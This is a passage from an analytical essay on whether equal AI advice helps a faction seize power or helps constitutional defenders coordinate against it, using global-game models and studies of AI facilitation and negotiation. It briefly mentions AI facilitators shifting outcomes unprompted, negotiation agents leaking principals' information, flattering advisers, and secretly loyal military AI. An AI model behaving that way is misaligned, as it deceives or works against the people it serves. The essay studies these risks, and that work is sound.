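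Premise 4 is plausible if an adviser only answers the questions of whoever is using it. It becomes doubtful if the same systems can also carry proposals between defenders and help them settle their terms. The premise is also stronger than the argument requires, because equal advice could make it a little easier for the defenders to agree and still favour the faction, if the faction gained more. We need a model to work out how much more the faction would have to gain.

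### A model of when resistance succeeds

Economists have a standard model, the global game, for situations in which many people must decide separately whether to act against something that only a large number of them can bring down. They have applied it to bank runs, currency crises and revolutions. Morris and Shin (2000) set out the general theory in *Global Games*, and Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, give the version that fits best here. In that version people attack a "status quo". In our case, the status quo is the faction's hold on power and the attackers are the defenders of the constitution.

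Each defender decides whether to resist. Those who resist lose *c*, a number between 0 and 1, whether or not resistance succeeds. If it succeeds, they also gain 1 and so end up 1 − *c* better off. Those who stay at home get 0. A defender should therefore resist if she thinks the chance of success is at least *c*.

Resistance succeeds if the share of defenders who resist reaches θ (theta), which measures the faction's strength. At θ = 0.3, the faction falls if at least 30% of the defenders resist. If θ is above 1, the faction survives even if all of them resist, and if θ is 0 or below, it collapses without any resistance.

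The cost *c* is what a defender risks divided by what she would gain by winning. It falls if resisting becomes less dangerous or takes less time, or if she comes to care more about the result.

Nobody knows θ exactly. Each defender has a slightly different estimate because she has talked to different people and read different reports. If these private estimates are very accurate, resistance in the model succeeds when θ is below 1 − *c* and fails when θ is above it.

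To see why, take a defender whose estimate leaves her exactly undecided. Defenders with more hopeful estimates will resist, and those with gloomier ones will stay at home. She can't tell how her estimate compares with theirs. If she is among the most hopeful, hardly anyone will join her, and if she is among the gloomiest, nearly everyone will. Morris and Shin show that she should treat every possible share of resisters, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. If success requires a share θ of the defenders to resist, she should therefore put its probability at 1 − θ. At θ = 0.7, for example, she sees a 30% chance that enough defenders will resist. She is undecided only when this probability equals her cost, *c*, so the dividing line is at θ = 1 − *c*.

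Defenders facing a faction of strength 0.9 would win if they all resisted, but they can't count on one another to do so. A defender whose estimate of θ is far above 1 stays at home whatever the others do. Someone with a slightly lower estimate knows that many others may have estimates that high, so she stays at home too, which gives people with still lower estimates a reason to do the same. A similar chain of reasoning starts with those who think the faction is about to collapse unaided, and it encourages people with slightly higher estimates to resist. The two chains meet at 1 − *c*. Morris and Shin don't claim that people consciously reason like this. They offer the undecided person's beliefs as a shortcut for finding the outcome.

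In the model, if one person could decide for all the defenders, they would resist and win whenever θ was 1 or less. Divided, they win only when θ is below 1 − *c*, so division lowers the threshold by *c*. When the cost *c* is 0.4, every faction with a strength between 0.6 and 1 survives, although the defenders all want to beat it and could if they acted together.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that before AI the faction's strength is 0.5 and the cost of resisting is 0.4. That strength is below the limit of 0.6, so resistance succeeds. Both sides then get the same excellent adviser. The faction learns to manage with fewer willing officials, which raises its strength to 0.7. Each defender learns more about her legal position and protections, which lowers her cost to 0.35.

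| | Faction's strength θ | Cost of resisting *c* | Resistance succeeds if θ is below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Succeeds |
| Equal advice | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Fails |
| Equal advice and cheaper joint action | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Succeeds |

In the second row, each defender is individually better off than before, but together they lose. In the third row, the faction keeps all its gains, but something has lowered the cost of joint action to 0.2, and the defenders win again.

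Equal advice shifts the balance towards the faction whenever it raises θ by more than it lowers *c*. Here θ rises by 0.2 and *c* falls by 0.05, so the defenders can lose even if premise 4 is somewhat false. But a shift towards the faction may not change the result. If θ had risen only to 0.6, the defenders would still have won, with half their earlier margin.

The faction could get the same result without becoming stronger, by making resistance more burdensome. With θ still at 0.5, raising *c* from 0.4 to 0.55 would be enough to defeat the defenders.

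These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much advice would change either quantity in a real country. The model is still useful for identifying what to compare, because people who argue about equal access often compare the quality of the advice instead.

A few defenders who are certain to resist can make a large difference. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, add to the model a group of defenders who resist whatever they think their chances are. If this group makes up a share *k* of the defenders, and the others know it, resistance succeeds when θ is below 1 − *c*(1 − *k*). In the second row of the table, the defenders would win if just over a seventh of them were committed. Committed defenders provide some of the numbers needed and make it safer for everyone else to join. The second effect depends on the others knowing about them,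 so a colonel who has privately resolved to refuse does less good than one whom others expect to refuse.

In other respects the model's assumptions favour the defenders. It assumes that they all want the faction to fail, that they all have the same powers, and that only those who resist benefit from victory, which removes the temptation to free ride. Real defenders will therefore often do worse than the formula predicts.

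Real struggles also last longer than one round. Angeletos and colleagues model repeated attempts and find that a failed attempt discourages the next one, because everybody now knows that the faction is stronger than they had hoped. If people resist as widely as the model allows and still fail, nobody will resist again until they have learned enough to revise that conclusion. Quiet periods can then alternate with periods when a new attempt is possible but may not happen. This gives defenders a reason to choose their first big confrontation carefully when a government is eroding a constitution over years. If the government is in fact weak, an adviser that keeps giving each defender new evidence of this might shorten the quiet period after a defeat.

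### When everyone knows the faction's strength

The limit of 1 − *c* depends on defenders having private and slightly different information. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, the unravelling never starts, and two outcomes are stable. Either all the defenders resist because they expect the others to, and the faction falls, or none resist because they expect no one else to.

Common knowledge of the faction's strength helps the defenders in the second row of the table, who were certain to lose with private information and now might win. But publishing an accurate estimate of that strength is a risk for the defenders in the first row, because they were already certain to win with private information and now might lose.

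When there are two stable outcomes, people need some way to know which one to expect. A trusted public signal can provide it, as when a court rules on live television or the leaders of rival parties announce that they will vote together. The signal need not contain any news. Morris and Shin observe that financial markets often react strongly when a central banker states the obvious. They think this can be rational, because each trader learns what all the other traders have just heard.

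Information doesn't have to be perfectly public to have this effect. Angeletos and colleagues work out how accurate private information must be, compared with what everyone shares, to guarantee a single outcome. The guarantee holds if *s* is no more than about 2.5 × *S*², where *S* is the typical error of the shared estimate of θ and *s* is the typical error of each private one (both are standard deviations). If the shared estimate is typically wrong by 0.5, the typical private error can be as large as 0.63. If the shared estimate is typically wrong by only 0.1, the typical private error can be no larger than 0.025.

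So the effect of equal access depends on how people use it. If every defender consults an adviser alone and gets a slightly different answer, the formula 1 − *c* still applies. If they all get the same accurate answer, and know that the others got it too, the result may depend on what they expect of one another. A faction will then have good reason to discredit their shared source.

### Do the worst-advised gain most?

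The value of advice also depends on what its user would have done without it. A president with forty lawyers gains little from AI legal advice, while a provincial judge with one overworked clerk might gain a great deal. 80,000 Hours worries more about AI concentrating power than about the opposite, but it accepts that competition could even out differences in capability between people if it keeps giving ordinary consumers better models.

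Suppose we could score the quality of each side's decisions from 0 to 100, and the president's office scores 80 and the judge 40. If the adviser brings everybody up to 85, the president gains 5 points and the judge gains 45, which is the best case for the view that equal access favours the defenders. But if the adviser makes everyone 15% better at what they already do, the president rises to 92 and the judge to 46, and the gap between them grows from 40 points to 46.

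Both patterns seem likely, for different kinds of question. The first fits questions that anyone could answer with enough time and training, such as whether an order is lawful or how courts abroad dealt with a similar decree. The second fits questions that depend on private information or on having staff to check and develop the answers. The winner of the Metaculus tournament added a good deal to commercial models, as we'd expect if the user's own resources still matter.

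Some defenders are already well advised. Constitutional courts are staffed by lawyers, and Korean party leaders needed no help to find the remedy for martial law. Junior officers, local officials, journalists at small newspapers and ordinary citizens have the most to learn. Better advice to them would matter most against a faction that needs many people to cooperate, because each of them would know better what they could safely refuse to do.

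By the same reasoning, equal advice can favour the faction, because some factions get terrible advice. Plotters can't consult widely without giving themselves away, and subordinates may be afraid to contradict a leader who has made up his mind. Yoon hardly consulted his cabinet, and Bolsonaro apparently misjudged two of his own commanders. Their opponents could freely consult law professors. If the quality of advice starts at 40 for the plotters and 60 for the defenders, an AI adviser that raises both to 85 helps the plotters more, unless it refuses to assist them or its provider notices what they are doing.

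Diminishing returns therefore favour whichever side had the worse advice before. A government like Hungary's under Fidesz, with skilled lawyers and years to plan, probably had little to learn, and its opponents may have had more to learn. In a coup or a self-coup, a few people plan in secret, often badly, so I expect the faction to gain more.

### Would good advice put plotters off?

About half of all coup attempts since 1950 have failed. Many of the plotters who failed would presumably not have tried if somebody competent had told them their chances. Honest advice to plotters might therefore protect a constitution.

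Whether AI advice would reduce the number of successful coups depends on how plotters misjudge their chances now. Suppose 20 groups would like to seize power. Ten are weak, with a 20% chance of success, and ten are strong, with an 80% chance. A group tries if it thinks success is more likely than not.

| How groups judge their chances | Attempts | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Badly, in both directions, so half of each kind try | 10 | 5 |
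| Too optimistically, so all of them try | 20 | 10 |
| Accurately, so only the strong ones try | 10 | 8 |

If plotters tend to be overconfident, accurate advice halves the number of attempts and prevents two of the ten successful coups. If they err in both directions, accurate advice raises the number of successful coups from five to eight, because it encourages strong groups that had underestimated themselves to act. Half of all attempts succeed in both of the first two rows of the table, so we can't use the historical success rate to tell which row describes the real world better.

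Machiavelli's remark that very few of the many conspiracies succeed points towards overconfidence, as do the cases of Yoon and Bolsonaro. It is reasonable to guess that leaders surrounded by loyal subordinates overestimate their chances. But such leaders may also prefer an adviser that agrees with them, and a flattering model wouldn't deter anyone. The table also leaves out how advice helps those who go ahead. If advice raised the strong groups' chance of success from 80% to 90%, they would succeed nine times rather than eight, and advice would prevent only one of the overconfident world's ten successful coups instead of two.

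A cancelled attempt isn't always a gain for the defenders. Bolsonaro and Yoon were convicted because they had tried. If someone had talked them out of it, they would have kept their freedom and their allies, and might have waited for a better moment or turned to slower methods. But failed coups can be bloody and give a government an excuse for repression. After the 2016 attempt in Turkey, Erdoğan's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees.

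Deterrence works best when the defenders are actually strong. In the threshold model, a well-informed faction never starts a fight when its strength is below 1 − *c*, because it knows it would lose. If easier joint action raises that limit from 0.65 to 0.80, a faction with a strength of 0.7 doesn't start a fight, and nobody has to resist. A badly informed faction might have tried anyway. Equal advice can therefore make the defenders' preparations more effective, if the faction's adviser knows about them and reports them honestly.

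In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's model, a ruler and an opposition leader who both know the ruler's true strength can spend money to influence what citizens believe about it. They do so only when the ruler's survival is in doubt. Good advice to both sides would presumably have a similar effect on struggles over a constitution, preventing many of the hopeless attempts and leaving the close ones, in which the defenders' ability to act together matters most.

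### Why a majority might not prevail

One reason for more optimism is that hardly anyone wants a handful of people to control a country, so the great majority ought to be able to prevent it. Zershaaneh Qureshi put this argument to Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, in a March 2026 podcast for 80,000 Hours. Qureshi pointed out that the likely losers include the general public, many people who are rich and powerful today, and the staff of every AI company that doesn't expect to finish first. Politicians also still need votes, and voters already distrust AI companies.

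The threshold model shows that a shared wish isn't enough, since all the defenders in the second row of the table want the faction to fail and they still lose. But the model also partly supports the optimist. Because *c* compares what people risk with what they stand to gain, it should be small when they believe they are about to lose their political rights for good. When *c* is 0.05, even divided defenders beat any faction with a strength below 0.95. If people saw the danger clearly and felt that the result depended on them, the majority would probably win.

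Hadshar's general answer is that existing checks on power developed over centuries to cope with human speeds and abilities, and that vast amounts of AI labour might bypass them. She thinks people might fail to organise in time mainly because change could be too fast or because they could lose the ability to understand what is happening. She includes unequal access to AI under the second reason.

The assumption of equal access removes the last of these only if it covers data and computing power as well as the model. Hadshar expects the powerful to understand events better than everyone else partly because they will have better models, more data, and the ability to turn money directly into millions of copies of an AI system working on their problems.

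Her worry about speed still holds even then, because an adviser speeds up only the work it does. Suppose a faction needs six days to work out its next move and one day to order it. The defenders also need six days to work out a reply, but then 24 more to agree on it. The faction makes about four moves for every reply. If both sides then get the same adviser, and it cuts the six days to almost nothing, the faction can move every day while the defenders still need 24 days to agree. The faction now makes 24 moves for every reply.

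Hadshar applies the point about speed mainly to sudden seizures of power after an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. She accepts that institutions would probably respond in time if the world kept changing at its present pace, but she expects change to speed up. Some of the scenarios that worry her also don't depend on an intelligence explosion. For example, a head of state could make the armed forces' AI systems personally loyal while several companies with similar technology competed to supply them.

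Equal access weakens the objection that people will lose their understanding of events. Those who can't keep up could ask a good AI system to explain what is happening, and Hadshar herself expects AI to make finding the truth much easier and more effective than it is for unaided people. She thinks the journalists and judges who act as checks will need such systems to handle the volume of information. If their systems are as good as the faction's, confusion caused by the pace of change should be manageable.

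Deliberate interference is harder to dismiss. The faction can use its adviser to mislead people, its targets can use theirs to detect the deception, and nobody knows which side would win. But the faction doesn't have to fool anyone completely, because a general who sees through a false story may still hold back from opposing the faction if she isn't sure that other generals have seen through it too.

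Equal access to advice also leaves secrecy in place. Hadshar expects it to be hard to find out who has the best models, who has the most computing power and what deals powerful people have made with each other. A model can't analyse information it hasn't been given, so a citizen and a minister who ask the same model the same question may get very different answers if only the minister can supply the relevant documents.

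People may also be busy with problems that seem more urgent than limits on executive power. Hadshar mentions war, unemployment and arguments over whether AI systems should have rights. Someone who has lost her job will probably ask her adviser how to find another or claim support, and good answers to those questions won't make her more likely to join a campaign about judicial appointments.

Some opponents could be bought. Hadshar fears that if AI makes the owners of capital extremely rich, many of those best placed to object will accept the money and give up their political power. This challenges the optimist's starting point, because people who have been paid enough may no longer mind the result. Better advice doesn't obviously help, since an adviser that faithfully served a wealthy senator's private interests might correctly tell him to take the offer.

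Her last reply concerns a later stage, when machines do most of the work and most of the fighting. Strikes would no longer put pressure on a government, and an uprising would stand no chance against an automated army. The model represents this case as a faction with θ above 1, which survives even if every defender resists. Equal access removes only one of the dangers that Forethought describes. A faction whose military AI systems were openly or secretly loyal to it could still become too strong for the defenders to stop, even if they all agreed to resist.

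## How AI could make it cheaper for defenders to act together

Making joint action easier can turn the defenders' defeat into a victory, as it did in the threshold model, unless the faction could beat all of them at once. In the example about speed, the faction could move every day once both sides had AI, while the defenders still needed 24 days of talks for each reply. An AI system that carried proposals between the defenders might shorten those talks. If it cut them to four days, the faction would make about four moves for every reply, as it did before either side had AI.

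The talks take so long because the defenders have to find allies, share sensitive information, agree on a plan, divide the burden, make their promises credible and learn that the others will act. The main proposal for using AI on these tasks is Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which describes tools that Forethought thinks near-term AI could support. Because such tools could also help a small group plot a coup, Forethought wants to speed up only the versions that do more good than harm, but it says it isn't yet confident which those are.

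Much of the promise comes from using a mediator to reduce the number of links needed. If twelve bodies deal with one another directly, 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs have to talk. If each deals only with a mediator, there are 12 links. For 300 people, the figures are 44,850 and 300.

A human chair also needs only 12 links, but she has to use them one at a time, so twelve half-hour conversations take her six hours. If the last one changes the plan, she has to go back to the others. An AI system can hold all twelve conversations in the same half-hour. It is also cheap compared with a professional facilitator. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, looked up 316 American meeting facilitators on one website and found that the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day.

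Fewer links don't make anyone more willing to compromise, however, and a single mediator exposes all twelve bodies to the same error.

### Finding allies

An official who doubts an order often can't ask her colleagues what they think, because asking would expose her. Forethought's remedy is "background networking". The official tells a private assistant what worries her and what she would be prepared to do. The assistant turns this into a profile and searches a registry of other people's profiles, which nobody can browse. When it finds a promising match, it tells each person just enough to decide whether to go further. In a cautious design, it would give names only if both agreed.

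The American non-profit Callisto runs a simple version of this without AI. It lets survivors of sexual assault make an encrypted record of who attacked them, and a legal adviser contacts them if somebody else names the same person. This works because names are easy to match. Two officials worried about the same scheme may describe it in quite different words, but language models are good at matching such descriptions.

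Forethought thinks current systems are good enough to start building these tools, and sees privacy as the main difficulty. States and companies can use the registry for surveillance if it is too open, and criminals can use it to find one another if it is completely closed. Surveillance is an acute danger for defenders, because the faction would want a list of officials who would refuse an unlawful order. Matching people with jobs or business partners could come soon, but matching potential dissenters inside a ministry needs much better security and is still only a design.

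### Sharing what each defender knows

When a government erodes a constitution gradually, the evidence is often scattered. An election official notices odd changes to the voter roll, an auditor notices odd payments, and a judge notices that sensitive cases keep going to the same colleague. Each fact has an innocent explanation, and secrecy rules may stop them from sharing what they have seen.

Forethought proposes two tools for this. In *confidential verification*, two bodies jointly appoint an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor reads one body's confidential records and asks for anything that seems missing. It then tells both bodies its answers, how good its access was, and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it. Finally, the operator deletes the records. A parliamentary committee could use this to learn that the security service had paid for a project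 outside its authorised budget, without learning the names of any agents.

*Structured transparency* describes a system that runs continuously and serves the public rather than two parties to a deal. An institution deposits its operating records in a secure environment that no person can browse. An AI system compares them with the institution's press releases, budgets and other public claims, and alerts a human overseer to any mismatch.

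Forethought thinks the simplest form of structured transparency is feasible now, because an oversight body could use AI to read documents it already has the right to see. Confidential verification is much harder, because both sides must be sure the auditor can't leak anything, and an institution that wants to deceive can doctor its records, perhaps with AI. Oversight bodies may also need new laws to get more data, and a legislature that supports the faction won't pass them.

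People who are free to share all their information may still not use it well. Alsobay and colleagues tested this by asking 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The researchers gave each participant only some of 30 facts about the cities. The full set clearly favoured one city, but the facts were distributed so that a worse city looked best to every individual. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Gradual erosion of a constitution is similar, because each defender may see only reassuring facts even though the full set is alarming.

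In 70 of the groups, the AI model GPT-4o acted as facilitator. It structured the discussion by prompting quiet members to speak and keeping a tally of pros and cons, but it was not supposed to recommend a city. These groups mentioned about three more facts than groups without help, and more than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, compared with 39% of the unaided groups.

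But only 23% of the AI-facilitated groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the unaided groups, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also worked out what each group would have chosen if it had added up the pros and cons its members mentioned. On that basis, 63% of the AI-facilitated groups would have chosen Eldoron. So at least four in ten of these groups had mentioned enough information to identify the best city but still chose a worse one.

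The human facilitators were ordinary participants with a page of instructions, and current models are much stronger than GPT-4o. A facilitator allowed to say "your own list favours Eldoron" might have done better, but defenders would then have to trust its judgement as well as its note-taking.

### Agreeing on a plan

Fast facilitation is Forethought's tool for helping groups of three to 300 people reach agreement. The system reads the background documents and talks privately with each participant. It then maps where people agree and disagree, and works out whose knowledge could still change that map. It sends everyone a summary and a proposal. Participants approve the proposal or object, and the system revises it until it is unlikely to gain more support. They don't have to be in the same place or take part at the same time.

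Forethought ranks this as the most achievable of its tools, partly because Google DeepMind built a research version, the Habermas Machine, that finds common ground between people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. About five people each write a short, private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election and shows the top statements to the group, whose members then rank them themselves. They write criticisms of the winner, and the machine produces a new set of statements. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

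The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in total. In one, the researchers asked a member of each group to act as mediator and offered a generous bonus for writing the statements the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine also brought people's opinions closer together. In one of the three main samples, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people read one another's opinions without a mediator, agreement didn't rise.

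The machine's first statements gave minority opinions weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave them somewhat more. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, add that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win the groups' approval.

The effects on individuals were modest. In 60% of the rounds, participants reported no change in their views. When a representative sample of 200 people used the machine to discuss nine national issues, it had no measurable effect on opinions about Brexit. The machine also doesn't check facts, so it can produce a popular statement that is wrong.

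*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critics' arguments that a system built to maximise agreement may neglect other purposes of deliberation, and that participants should be able to trace and contest how it used their words. In practical politics, a party leader who brings a joint text back to her members will also have to explain where each clause came from.

Later trials put AI into live conversations, with less success. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide real donations among charities. Each discussion lasted up to five minutes, and groups that agreed more had more influence over where $7,200 went. In the larger of the two studies, 225 groups held discussions with two kinds of AI facilitator and without one.

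The AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, though most participants preferred having one. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but participation in the transcripts was no more equal than before. The facilitators also affected where the money went. One lowered a women's charity's share by 5.5 percentage points compared with unaided groups, apparently without being told to. When the AI summarised a discussion, it often repeated an unusual proposal, which made the proposal seem more respectable.

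Without AI, the median group already scored 91 out of 100 on the researchers' agreement scale after the first round, which left little room for improvement. But *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) also concludes from recent live trials that AI facilitation rarely improves consensus, even though people like it.

A further trial suggests that reaching agreement may even make a plan less useful. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a public website where AI agents deliberated for their users. They compared ten ways of turning the agents' opinions into one statement, and used other AI models to judge the results. The statements that most agents recognised as their own tended to be vague, while those that named who should do what, and by when, won less support.

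A faction's opponents will easily agree to "defend the constitution by all lawful means", but a plan that could stop the faction may need to be more specific. For example, it may require public employees to stay at home on Thursday and four named party leaders to go to the parliament building at noon. Each detail makes the plan more useful but also gives somebody a reason not to sign it.

### How much a small discussion resembles a crisis

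Three to five volunteers in a chat room are somewhat similar to the real defenders, because the people who have to agree during a coup may be a handful of party leaders. A 15-minute round would also fit into the night of 3 December 2024 in Seoul. A joint statement can also be valuable in itself, because it shows soldiers and officials that rival parties agree.

The differences in authority are larger. The volunteers spoke only for themselves, whereas a party leader has to persuade her party to agree, and a court can't negotiate its ruling with politicians because it would lose much of the authority that makes the ruling useful. An AI mediator could tell other defenders when the court was due to rule and help them prepare for either result, but it would have to keep the judges out of the bargaining.

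The volunteers also had no enemies among them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues say that participants must be ready to contribute in good faith. In a real crisis, a few of the supposed defenders may work for the faction and use their criticisms to delay or weaken the plan. The volunteers also didn't risk losing their careers or going to prison by agreeing.

Some of the differences may make AI look less useful than it would be. People who disagree sharply have more to gain from a mediator than groups that already score 91 out of 100. In the charity experiment, participants who said they cared more about the result also wanted a facilitator more. This is only weak evidence that a facilitator would help them more, because people can want one without benefiting from it.

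Researchers can't easily settle this by simulating a crisis with AI agents. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* cites several studies in which groups of AI agents behaved differently from human groups and failed to reproduce how conflicts develop. On present evidence, AI can help people draft a statement they can all accept, but nobody has yet shown that it can help rival institutions carry out a risky plan.

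### Dividing the burden

Defenders who agree on a plan may still want somebody else to do the unpleasant part. When six Hungarian parties agreed to run joint candidates in 2022, only one party could have the candidate in each of the 106 districts, and the others had to stand aside.

In Forethought's automated negotiation, each party would have its own AI delegate. The delegate reads the party's documents and asks its leaders about anything important that remains unclear. The delegates then talk to a neutral mediator, which keeps each side's private limits confidential. The mediator searches for a division that every party would accept. Each delegate takes it back to its party's leaders with an explanation of what their side gained and gave up, and the leaders decide whether to accept it.

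An AI mediator can miss a possible deal if the parties lie about what they would accept. Suppose one party would give up as many as ten districts to form an alliance, and another would join for eight. They could agree, but the first has a reason to say that it can spare only six, and the second to say that it needs twelve. A mediator that believes them both will report that no deal is possible. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in a wide class of bargains like this, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal unless an outsider subsidises it. A better AI system can't overcome that limit, but it can try to reduce what the parties gain by lying, or to find deals over several issues at once, where there is more to share.

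AI agents can already handle small bargains. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a one-week market in which 69 employees each had $100 to spend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* says the company wanted to see whether agents could work out what people wanted and make deals they would be happy with. The company's Claude models interviewed the employees and then did all the negotiating. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, the deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each.

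Some employees had a stronger model than others. On average, the stronger model got $2.68 more per item when it sold and paid $2.45 less when it bought. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the people with weaker agents didn't realise they were doing worse. Equal access therefore matters among the defenders as well as between them and the faction. A large party with a stronger agent could push most of the risk onto a small civic group without the group noticing, and the alliance might break up if the group later found out.

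An agent can also fail its own side while appearing to succeed. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that an agent could close every deal and still breach its duties to the person it represents, for example by giving away private information. In commercial contracts, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), an agent may create value, hand it to the other side, or destroy it through delay. If the same agent negotiates hundreds of contracts, it may repeat an error in all of them.

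People could catch such errors by checking what their agents do, but Low and colleagues found that they seldom check. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the website's own system, only eight had ever revised one. An agent's opinions were also noticeably more similar to those of other agents when it wrote from its stored notes instead of interviewing its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

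Researchers have few other results to rely on. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a few of which let the AI make decisions. It also cites an experiment in which people who delegated their choices to agents cooperated more to avoid a shared loss. That experiment is encouraging, but Forethought itself says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation doesn't exist today. For now, leaders could safely use such a system to prepare for talks, but it would be rash to let it make the final agreement.

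### Making promises credible

A senator may be willing to vote to remove the president if twenty colleagues join him. Twenty colleagues may feel the same, but nobody wants to be the first to say so in public. A *conditional pledge* can solve this problem because it binds only once enough people have signed.

The organiser writes down exactly what the senators are promising, how many must sign and by when. Each senator signs privately, and the system checks that the signature is genuine. If too few sign by the deadline, the system deletes the list, and no one learns who was on it. If enough sign, it publishes all the names at the same time. A senator who would act if enough others did can therefore sign without risking having to act alone, as long as the system doesn't leak the names.

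People may also set different conditions for acting. Suppose ten officials would each refuse an order if enough of the ten refused together. Counting themselves, two of them need at least four people to refuse, two need five, and the others need six, seven, eight, eight, ten and twelve. None of them will refuse first, so without help they all follow the order.

A computer can solve this by starting with all ten names and repeatedly removing anyone whose condition isn't met. The official who wants twelve drops out, which leaves nine. The one who wants ten then drops out, which leaves eight. Everyone left wants eight or fewer, so all eight can refuse together. This calculation needs no AI, but language models would help with conditions people express in ordinary words, such as "only if somebody from the governing party joins and the bar association supports us", and could warn the organiser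 when two people's conditions contradict each other.

Pledges do less to prevent free riding. If the 1,000 businesses that needed $100,000 for a lawsuit each promise $100 on condition that all 1,000 sign, nobody can free ride, because a single refusal stops the lawsuit. But this also lets one careless or hostile owner block it. If the organiser needs only 900 signatures, at about $111 each, the lawsuit can go ahead despite 100 refusals, but then every owner has a reason to hope to be one of the 100 who don't pay.

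The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed an improvement in 1998, the dominant assurance contract. If too few people sign, the organiser pays a small bonus to those who did. With a $5 bonus and the rule that all 1,000 must sign, an owner who signs gains $5 if the scheme fails and $400 if it succeeds. An owner who refuses gets nothing either way, so signing is the better choice whatever the others do. However, the organiser might have to pay out almost $5,000. Forethought mentions the idea as a way to fund the search for groups that don't exist yet.

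It is also hard to bind defenders to their pledges. An organiser can hold money in advance but can't hold a senator's vote, and a judge should never promise how she will rule. For most defenders, the penalty for breaking a pledge is public embarrassment. For other agreements, Forethought suggests cheap AI arbitration, in which a neutral system would hear both sides, decide whether anyone had broken the terms, and release deposits or impose penalties. It notes that this works only if the courts recognise the decisions or the contract can enforce itself. Defenders can't count on courts that the faction has captured.

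Simple conditional pledges are well established. Crowdfunding sites have used them for years, and some American states have pledged to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the participating states hold a majority of all electors. Maryland was the first to join, in 2007, and almost twenty years later the agreement still hadn't reached its threshold. A pledge makes it safe for willing people to come forward, but it can't increase their number.

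### Knowing that the others will act

In a crisis, the defenders still have to move at the same time. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1974 how a trusted adviser could help. Suppose the commanders of the army and the air force are each deciding whether to publicly refuse an unlawful order. If both refuse, the faction collapses, and each is 4 points better off than if both had stayed silent. If only one refuses, the faction arrests him and he loses 6 points.

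| | Air force refuses | Air force stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Army refuses** | Army +4, air force +4 | Army −6, air force 0 |
| **Army stays silent** | Army 0, air force −6 | Army 0, air force 0 |

The army commander should refuse if he thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the air force will join him. If he puts the chance at 50%, refusing has an expected value of −1, so he stays silent. The air force commander reasons the same way, and the order goes ahead although both wanted to stop it.

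Now suppose that both commanders trust an adviser and know that it sends "act now" either to both of them or to neither. When the army commander receives the message, he knows that the air force commander has received it too. If he expects her to follow it, he gains 4 by refusing and nothing by staying silent, so he refuses. She has the same reason to refuse. Neither can do better by ignoring the advice while the other follows it. Aumann called such an arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*.

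The message works only because the two commanders receive it together. If the adviser tossed a separate coin for each of them, the army commander could not infer from his own message what the air force commander had heard. His estimate would return to 50%, and he would stay silent.

Following the advice can still be worthwhile if messages sometimes go missing or joint refusal sometimes fails. If each commander has a 5% chance of missing the message, following it is still worth 3.5 points on average. If the messages always arrive but joint refusal fails one time in ten, and each commander loses 6 points when it does, following the advice is worth 3 points on average. It stops being worthwhile when joint refusal fails four times in ten.

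An adviser can also tell people to do different things. In the volunteer's dilemma, where each official gained 10 if the constitution survived and lost 2 by acting, two officials left to themselves both waited 4% of the time and both acted 64% of the time, when only one needed to. An adviser that tosses a coin to decide which official to tell to act and which to tell to wait avoids both mistakes. The official told to act does so because she knows nobody else will, and her colleague can wait because he knows she will act. The constitution survives every time, and each official's average result rises from 8 to 9.

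Both commanders could also ignore the adviser, and that outcome would be stable, as it is with other kinds of communication. The adviser therefore needs a reputation before the crisis begins, and each defender has to know that the others trust it. Defenders could build some of this trust by using the adviser for ordinary business or in rehearsals.

A church bell or a party whip could also send a signal to act, but an AI adviser could first ask every defender in confidence whether he or she was ready, send the signal only if enough said yes, and explain to each what he or she could lawfully do. Technology for instructing many people at once is already on sale. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, describe campaign apps that send supporters a request and an individually worded post to publish under their own names. One such app, LogiVote, has confirmed clients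 in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Kunst and colleagues regard these apps mainly as a threat, because the apps can make a centrally directed campaign look spontaneous. The apps are good evidence that instructions can be delivered this way, but nobody has yet built an adviser that rival parties and generals would all trust.

### What happened when older tools made coordination easier

The best evidence that easier communication can change what people do in real politics predates modern AI. After Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, people in many cities protested against electoral fraud. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied the role of VK, the country's main social network, in these protests.

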